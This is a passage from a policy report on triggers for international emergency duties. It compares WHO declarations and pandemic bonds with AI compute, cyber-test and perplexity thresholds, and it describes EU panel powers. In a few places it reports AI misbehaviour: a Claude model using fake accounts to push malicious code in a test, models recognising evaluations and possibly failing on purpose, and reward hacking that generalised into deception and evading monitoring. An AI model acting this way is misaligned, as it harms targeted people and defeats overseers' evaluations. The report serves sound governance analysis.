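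Many richer countries did not react strongly either. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, but the panel also called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments took strong measures only after Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, although that word then had no legal meaning under the Regulations. The week's delay caused by the committee's split probably mattered less than the month in which governments did little after the declaration.

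Mpox was the first emergency that a Director-General declared against the view of the committee's majority. The virus was spreading in dozens of countries where it had been rare, but it had killed few people, and members disagreed about whether its spread justified declaring an emergency. Cases began to fall within weeks of the declaration. Vaccination and changes in behaviour among the men most at risk probably explain most of that decline, but it is hard to say how much the declaration contributed to either.

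In May 2026 Tedros did not wait for the committee at all. Laboratories had confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the usual Ebola virus, on 15 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) goes through the three conditions one by one:

- **Extraordinary:** eight of the first 13 samples were positive, at least four health workers had died, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment. The true outbreak was probably much larger than the known one.
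- **A risk to other states:** two travellers from Congo with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Kampala, the Ugandan capital.
- **Coordination:** countries needed help to find cases and expand the response.

Both affected governments had been consulted and had cooperated. In that case, the Regulations direct the Director-General to ask the committee about recommendations rather than about the declaration itself. But another paragraph of the Regulations lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider before declaring an emergency. Whether he needed that advice first became less pressing when the committee agreed with him on 19 May.

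The alarm was fast, but there were already 80 suspected deaths, so the outbreak had gone unnoticed for some time. Uganda contained its part of the epidemic. *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists, counts 20 confirmed cases and two deaths there. In Congo, confirmed cases reached 5,514 by 22 August, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) puts them at 11,613 by 17 November, with 5,678 deaths. WHO considers insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Both countries came under the same declaration on the same day, so the difference in their outcomes must have other causes.

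### How consistently have committees applied the conditions?

In 2020, Lucia Mullen and colleagues read 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks and noted which of the three conditions for declaring an emergency each one relied on. They found that committees often interpreted the conditions vaguely and inconsistently, and often failed to explain which ones an outbreak had met. These poor explanations make it impossible for outsiders to tell a scientific disagreement from a political one, although they don't prove that the decisions were wrong. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, which supports a separate emergency mechanism run by the African Union's health agency, notes that the committees' membership and deliberations have also drawn frequent scrutiny.

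The earlier step, in which governments decide what to report, has a similar weakness. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) recommended more prescriptive criteria and better training for the officials who use them.

*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argues that a country's need for outside help should become a primary condition for declaring an emergency. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa quickly overwhelmed local health services, and an assessment that focuses on current case numbers can miss such a threat until it is already an epidemic. This condition seems right for countries with weak health systems, but it would have made little difference to the decision on COVID-19, because that outbreak began in a country that could test, isolate and build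 hospitals.

### The price of raising the alarm

In its May 2026 declaration, WHO advised every country against closing borders or restricting travel and trade, because such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings and obstruct the response. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) repeated on 22 May that it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry.

Many governments did so anyway. According to the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026), Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry for travellers from the affected countries two days after the declaration. The United States barred non-citizens who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan, and Canada barred residents of all three for 90 days. South Sudan had no confirmed cases when WHO issued its recommendations. The Dutch airline KLM then cancelled flights to Uganda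 because its crews would have faced entry bans elsewhere. The European Union's health security committee, by contrast, considered even entry screening unnecessary.

Uganda, itself subject to these bans, also closed its border with Congo (PBS, *Uganda closes its border with Congo*). By August the United States had tightened its rules. The CDC (2026), the American public health agency, announced that even US citizens could not board a commercial flight home within 21 days of being in Congo.

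Some of these measures may break the binding rule against unnecessary restrictions, but the rule is hard to enforce. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare found that 58 countries also exceeded or disregarded WHO's travel advice during the earlier West African epidemic.

Governments therefore have a reason to keep quiet about outbreaks. A country that reports one can expect to lose trade and visitors at once, while help may come late or not at all. At the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022, the epidemiologist David Heymann said that some countries had not reported infections under the older Regulations because they wanted to protect their economies. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus promptly in November 2021, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. Tedros also warned that the Ebola bans could discourage openness about cases, according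 to The Express Tribune (2026).

The prospect of the same harms discourages declarations, as the emails of 2014 and the committee's reasoning in 2019 show. But withholding a declaration may protect a country less than officials hope. Several airlines had stopped flying to Liberia and Sierra Leone before the declaration of August 2014, and the Omicron bans followed a scientific announcement, not a new emergency declaration. If other countries react to news of an outbreak, delaying a declaration may not prevent bans.

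An AI treaty could create the same incentive. A developer that found and reported a dangerous capability in its own model might be the first to face restrictions, while rivals that had not looked for the capability carried on.

### One decision-maker or a committee?

A committee that must agree can deadlock, and the mpox committee would have blocked a declaration if its vote had been binding. Giving the decision to one person removes that risk and lets the public know whom to blame. The Regulations require the Director-General to publish the committee's membership and views, so outsiders can see when he departs from its advice.

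The Director-General is not independent of governments, however. Governments elect the Director-General and fund WHO, and its staff cannot investigate an outbreak without the affected country's cooperation. The Director-General can also delay a declaration by not convening the expert committee, and in 2014 nobody could force Chan to convene it. Tedros had the legal power to declare an emergency on 23 January 2020 but waited for a clearer majority, then overrode a majority in 2022. The Regulations were essentially the same both times, so the difference lay in his judgment, and perhaps in what he had learned from the first decision.

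The order of events in 2026 may be the best compromise so far. The Director-General declared the emergency first, and an expert committee reviewed the decision within two days. The committee's disagreement would not have cancelled the declaration, whereas the emergency limits in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues lapse unless a council confirms them. Waiting for the committee would have made the delay four days instead of two. The larger benefit of acting first was that a split among experts could not have stopped the declaration while the evidence was still limited.

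### A higher alarm level

A committee that considers an outbreak serious but uncertain has only two possible answers, so it has to either overstate or understate the outbreak. The divided committee of January 2020 complained of this and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. An independent panel had made a similar suggestion after the West African Ebola epidemic.

Governments added a level in 2024, but above the existing one. A "pandemic emergency" is an international health emergency caused by a communicable disease that also meets four further conditions:

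- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The new level would have given Tedros a legal term for what he announced in March 2020. It would not have helped in January 2020, when the experts wanted a way to warn the world before they were sure. WHO can still vary its advice within a single declaration. In May 2026 it rated the Ebola risk as very high for Congo, high for Uganda and the region, and low for everyone else, and wrote different recommendations for each group. Grading advice this way may achieve much of what an intermediate level would, without giving governments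 another threshold to dispute. But newspapers put the declaration in their headlines, not the grades, and Canada adopted one of the stricter bans despite being in the low-risk group.

WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024. States had ten months to reject them, and the amendments entered into force a year after the notice for every state that did not. The United States rejected them in July 2025, citing its sovereignty, and Italy and Israel also rejected them. Four states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments (Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia) had longer to decide, and their start date was September 2026.

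WHO decided against the higher level for Ebola in its May declaration and again in August, when the Director-General followed the committee's advice, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). A different decision would have changed little under the Regulations alone, because the duties on access to vaccines and medicines are the same at both levels.

### Would a declaration oblige anyone to supply vaccines?

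The Pandemic Agreement is meant to attach more consequences to the higher level of alert, a pandemic emergency. WHO members adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. Under Article 12, drug companies that join a sharing system would get rapid access to samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. In return, once the Director-General determined that there was a pandemic emergency, each company would have to offer WHO a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests for that pathogen as it produced them. At least 10% of production would be donated, and WHO could buy the rest of the offered share at affordable prices.

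This would be a real trigger, since a finding under the Regulations would activate a duty to deliver goods. The duty would fall on companies through contracts with WHO, not directly on states. But the agreement expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans.

None of this is in force. The agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt an annex with the details of the sharing system, which they have not finished. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Governments missed their first target for finishing the annex, May 2026. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, with a draft definition that depends on a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic emergency (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The leadership of the negotiations changed in November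 (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). At the end of the November round, governments recommitted to finishing in time for the annual meeting in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

A declaration today therefore does not oblige any company to supply anything. If the system comes into force, declaring a pandemic emergency will benefit some governments more and cost manufacturers more. Tedros could declare the 2022 mpox emergency against expert advice partly because the declaration had so little legal effect. If a declaration redirected a fifth of the world's vaccine production, a successor would probably face more pressure before making it and more demands for review afterwards.

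### The bonds that paid by formula

The World Bank tried to remove judgment altogether. In 2017 it set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which included $425 million of insurance for the world's poorest countries. Investors bought bonds that paid high interest, and lost some or all of their money if an epidemic met conditions written into the contract. Neither WHO's declaration nor anyone's opinion counted. For the largest payment on a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

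- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- At least 2,500 people had died.
- At least 20 of the deaths were outside the first country.
- The number of cases was still growing at a statistically significant rate.

The Ebola outbreak of 2018–2020 killed more than 2,200 people in Congo but only a handful in Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. A separate cash fund, whose payouts were decided by people, provided about $60 million. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the design guaranteed money would arrive too late to stop an epidemic from growing.

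On 17 April 2020, eleven weeks after WHO's declaration, the firm that did the calculations confirmed that COVID-19 had met the conditions. By then the world had more than two million confirmed cases. The payment was $195.84 million for 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

Governments could not have delayed the payment by lobbying, and officials did not have to fear the consequences of triggering it. But the conditions were chosen partly to attract investors to the bonds, and investors wanted payouts to be rare and easy to verify. Confirmed deaths are easy to verify, yet they are recorded weeks after infections and only where laboratories can test for the disease. The twelve-week wait alone ruled out the early response that the facility was supposed to fund. The World Bank let the facility close in 2021 and dropped its plans for a second one.

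## Can AI capability be measured well enough to trigger a duty?

The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out based on confirmed deaths, a measure that anyone could check but that triggered payment too late to help. A measure of AI capability would have to trigger duties in time and meet three other requirements. Systems above the threshold must be more dangerous than those below it. Rival countries must be able to repeat the measurement, since China is unlikely to accept duties based on a number that only American companies can produce. The measure must also remain accurate when developers who know the rule try to stay under the threshold without giving up any capability.

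Ozone negotiators could count tonnes of CFCs and check the count against air samples. No measure of AI capability is that good. The main candidates are the computation used in training, tests of what a finished model can do, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

### Training compute

The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in most draft treaties can trigger a duty earlier than other measures, because developers can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts. Outsiders can also partly check that amount against a developer's chips and electricity use.

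Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree over whether to count only the computation used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, or also the computation used in later training and when the model runs. This choice matters more each year. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers have made little progress in scaling up pretraining since GPT-4. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried a further tenfold increase with GPT-4.5 and then retired the model. The large gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as coding problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Early in this shift, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in America, Europe and China were largely based on the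 assumption that more capable systems would come from bigger pretraining runs.

Compute also tracks risk less well as methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a run just under a limit of 10²⁵ operations would produce a model that would once have needed 8 × 10²⁵. The real rate is uncertain and may be rising. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers gains in efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. (METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models.)

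Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept this and treat compute as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination. After a false trigger, the developer then has to go through a round of tests but doesn't lose the product. The filter doesn't prevent missed triggers, because nobody examines dangerous models trained below the limit.

### What the hardest cyber test found

The closer examination would consist of capability evaluations. The clearest result so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The model has to break in without human help. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s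 hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

This test separates models more clearly than most. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, which would happen less than one time in twenty if its true success rate were below 78%. AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the highest level on OpenAI's scale of cyber risk.

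The test conditions limit what the result shows. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Switching off the safeguards makes sense if a treaty regulates what a model could do after someone steals it or removes its protections. A treaty covering the risk from the public product would need a different test. Experts can run either test, but choosing between them requires deciding which risk the treaty should cover.

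AISI's Zero Energy test took five months to build, and the first models to beat it did so the first time AISI tried them on it. AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. No model had completed the institute's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April 2026. If later models also succeed every time, Zero Energy can no longer be used to distinguish between them. If a treaty annex named a particular test, that test could become obsolete before an opt-out period had ended.

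A fixed test also becomes easier to game as more people learn its contents. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of that gap may come from the newer flaws being harder, and some from the older ones having appeared in the model's training data. Either way, it is hard to make a trigger test both repeatable by rivals and resistant to gaming, because rivals need the test to repeat it and a developer that has the test can train for it.

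### Why absence is harder to show

One successful break-in proves that a model can break in, at least under the test conditions. A model that fails may still be capable of it, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or because it may succeed only occasionally.

A model that can breach a network in one attempt out of twenty has a 54% chance of failing every run in a twelve-run test. An attacker who paid for a hundred attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, those attempts would total about $17,000.

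Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how a negative finding can mislead. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI then found that the same model compromised AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The two tests used different targets, so both findings may be correct. But a technical body with only the first finding could reasonably have decided that the model was below the threshold.

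Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's definition of that level includes, for example, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. A treaty could likewise apply a duty whenever a developer cannot rule out the capability. Fewer such models would then escape the duty, but because it is hard to show that a model lacks the capability, the duty could eventually apply to almost every strong model.

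Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In December 2026 AISI reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation of its analysis the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

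This awareness has already led to a dispute over how to interpret a test result. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real software developer. Newer Claude models behaved better when testers replayed the scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. If it came from awareness, it may not carry over to ordinary use. This problem is worse for tests of behavior than for tests of capability, because a model cannot fake a successful break-in, although it could fail on purpose.

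### Does the model help a person do harm?

A test on a computer also leaves out the people who would use the model. Luca Righetti suggested a randomised trial, which would include them, and Hong and colleagues have since run a similar one that did not involve making a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

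Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The two groups did not differ significantly on the core set or on any single task, although the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it.

This study is better evidence about real help to novices than any score on a biology quiz, and it suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people finished that even a doubled completion rate, about ten people against five, would have been hard to tell from chance. The researchers estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

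The results of the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, also appeared only in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. If a treaty had required a trial like this before imposing a duty, the results would have covered models that people were already replacing.

### How perplexity works

Perplexity avoids many of these difficulties because measuring it requires no simulated network or volunteers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To measure perplexity, testers give the model a text it has never seen and check how much probability it assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

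Suppose a text has three tokens to predict, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the same as if each probability were 1/4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 2.

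Researchers usually report the logarithm, which is also called the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n correct tokens. The first model in the example has a log-perplexity of 1.39 and the second 0.69.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published these scores for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argued for using them to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that major new capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8, and he expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would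 not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

This proposal is for companies, but it has much of the structure of a treaty trigger, with a number that brings a restriction into force and a condition for lifting it. Perplexity also has an advantage in timing, because developers can measure it during pretraining.

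Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki associates a log-perplexity of about 0.76 with one recent model. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. By comparison, even an uncontested adjustment under the ozone treaty takes about a year.

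Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is probably real, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it may be an artefact of the measurement and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data.

### The dispute over perplexity limits

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with his own company's scores. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, mainly because it does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the figures he used, with capability scores from an internal Anthropic index:

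| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. A compute threshold that counted only pretraining could have had the same result. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed nearly all the progress of that period.

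Kaplan also thinks a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can go on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

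Comparing perplexity between companies is also a problem, though a more manageable one. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. In the earlier example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/64. The perplexity is 4 if the text is divided into three tokens but 2 if it is divided into six, even though the model predicted the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the distortion. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not hard and that the company had not yet proposed a specific rule.

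Gaming is harder to prevent. Under such a limit, a developer would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model trained never to produce the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once. But a company might also change how it divides text into tokens, or train its model on something other than predicting the next token, for reasons unrelated to the limit, which would make it unclear what counts as gaming. Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

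Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. The limit misses the later stages of training, but they think this makes it incomplete rather than harmful, and that companies could add other limits later. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, which could lead to a sudden advance if the limit ended or somebody stole the methods. Pachocki himself had named several weaknesses, including that companies are hard to compare and that the limit isn't tied to any particular danger.

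That last weakness matters most for a treaty. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. A limit of 0.70 may be clear and still be far from the point where danger begins. Kaplan would therefore add measures of the finished model's capability and of its tendency to evade monitoring. This seems right, but it brings back the difficulties of capability evaluations.

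### Who holds the evidence

A few companies hold most of the evidence for any of these measures. OpenAI calculated its perplexity scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Two METR reviews of Anthropic show how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. Their best guess was that the risk was low, though mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They found the report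 far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its second review, which covered AI's contribution to Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold. In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came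 from AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but readers still had to trust METR's judgment about evidence they could not see. Anthropic's reason is plausible, which makes the problem harder for a treaty, because the data that best show how fast a company is advancing may also be the data its rivals most want. Those rivals' governments would be parties to the agreement.

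Five days later Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Its policy allows either basis. Acting on expectations gives an earlier warning, which is valuable if the pace of progress doubles while a committee is still collecting data. But only Anthropic has most of the information behind its forecast, and a rival with the same prospects could forecast slower progress and avoid the duty. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and the August risk report lists an update to it.

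### What if scientists can give only a range?

Better access and better tests would reduce the uncertainty about AI capability, but scientists may still be unable to say exactly where the danger begins. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have studied how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. Their subject was climate change, but they used abstract games.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to twenty chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

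Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips, and most of them succeeded. Others knew only that the number would be between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. These groups bought so few chips that they were almost certain to suffer the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference when players knew the threshold.

If a group needs 150 chips and has 149, a player who spends €1 on the last one avoids a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 payment. Each player therefore does better by leaving the purchase to others, because a €1 chip returns only €0.20 to its buyer, even though it is worth €2 to the whole group.

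By the same arithmetic, buying the last chips is worthwhile for each player only if the range is no more than about 16 chips wide. In a second study, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges. They found that groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrower than such a dividing line and almost never did when it was wider. Research that somewhat narrows a wide range may therefore have no effect on behaviour, but narrowing it a little further could make cooperation possible.

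These were one-off games among students playing for a few euros. The players were equal and all faced the same loss. In AI, two states have most of the capability, each may hope to gain from being first, and governments do not agree that there is a threshold to avoid. Two governments that deal with each other for years might cooperate better than ten strangers, or worse if each thinks it can win. The players also had no way to punish anyone, while a treaty can include penalties.

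If the result does carry over, writing a precise limit into a treaty will not be enough. A state that trains a model slightly beyond the limit adds only a little to the risk, since nobody knows where the danger begins, but it keeps the whole advantage over its rivals. Fear of the danger would then do little to restrain states, so the treaty would have to give them other reasons to comply, such as the trade restrictions that made it costly to stay outside the ozone agreement.

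Governments would also have to decide which part of the scientists' range counts. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index and publishes an uncertainty range with most scores. Suppose a treaty had set its threshold at 156 on that index:

| Model | Released | Estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
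| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | From 156.1 |

If the duty arose as soon as a model might have passed the threshold, GPT-5.2 Pro would have triggered it in December. Using the central estimate would have delayed it until February, and requiring near-certainty, until March. The scientists would have supplied the same numbers in each case. The tuna commission made a similar choice before anyone ran the formula, when it accepted up to a 15% chance that a stock would fall below its danger level.

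## What powers do existing and proposed AI bodies have?

Setting a threshold means choosing which part of the scientists' range of estimates counts, and no AI body can yet make that choice with automatic legal effect. The European Union's Scientific Panel comes closest. It can oblige a regulator to decide within two weeks whether to act on a warning, but it can't dictate the decision. The United Nations' panel can only publish. Governments have mostly proposed new standards and meetings, so stronger powers exist only in researchers' draft treaties.

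### How the EU panel raises an alarm

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable terms of two years. Most of them work in academia, according to the European Commission. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Their main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. The steps come from the Act and from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

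1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
2. They need reason to suspect one of two things, set out in the European Commission's *Article 90*. Either the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
3. More than half of all members, or 31 of 60, must approve the alert.
4. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the company.
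5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or to close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only once it has the answer.
6. Before acting, the AI Office informs a board of member states. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company for changes, up to taking the model off the market.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, which suits a subject where waiting for proof leads to missed triggers. But the majority vote makes false alarms less likely.

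After the panel issues an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers, so the AI Office could lawfully close an alert that all 60 experts supported. The Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. The panel is therefore at step one of the five-step scale of expert power, where the authorities may ignore the advice, although here they must decide by a deadline.

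### What an alert adds to the compute threshold

The second ground for an alert exists because the Act's automatic rule can miss models with systemic risk. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof.

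Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

The presumption does not cover a model trained with less computation, however capable it is. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert, based on factors such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of users. The same duties then apply. An alert could therefore lead to the designation of a small model that reinforcement learning had made unusually good at breaking into networks. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

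The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. This is default adoption, but officials rather than scientists make the proposal. The procedure also operates among 27 states that already accept majority decisions and a common court, and a global treaty could not assume that its parties would accept either.

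### Who sees the evidence

The panel can't itself demand documents from a developer, but a rapporteur (the member leading a task) can ask the Commission to demand them if at least a third of the members agree (20 of 60). The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office can refuse, for example to protect trade secrets.

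If the company hands the documents over, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read them, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without seeing the main evidence for it. METR's readers had the same problem when Anthropic redacted its data, but here the people who can't see the evidence would include most of those voting. The restriction has a good reason, since companies would probably resist disclosure more if 60 people could read their secrets. But it also makes 31 votes harder to collect when the evidence is most sensitive.

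Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative face further disadvantages. The right to request documents belongs to a rapporteur appointed by the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's research centre run. It is unclear whether members acting on their own initiative would count as rapporteurs. The Commission also pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members can still prepare an alert independently, but these rules give them reasons to work on the AI Office's questions instead of their own.

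### The first investigation began without an alert

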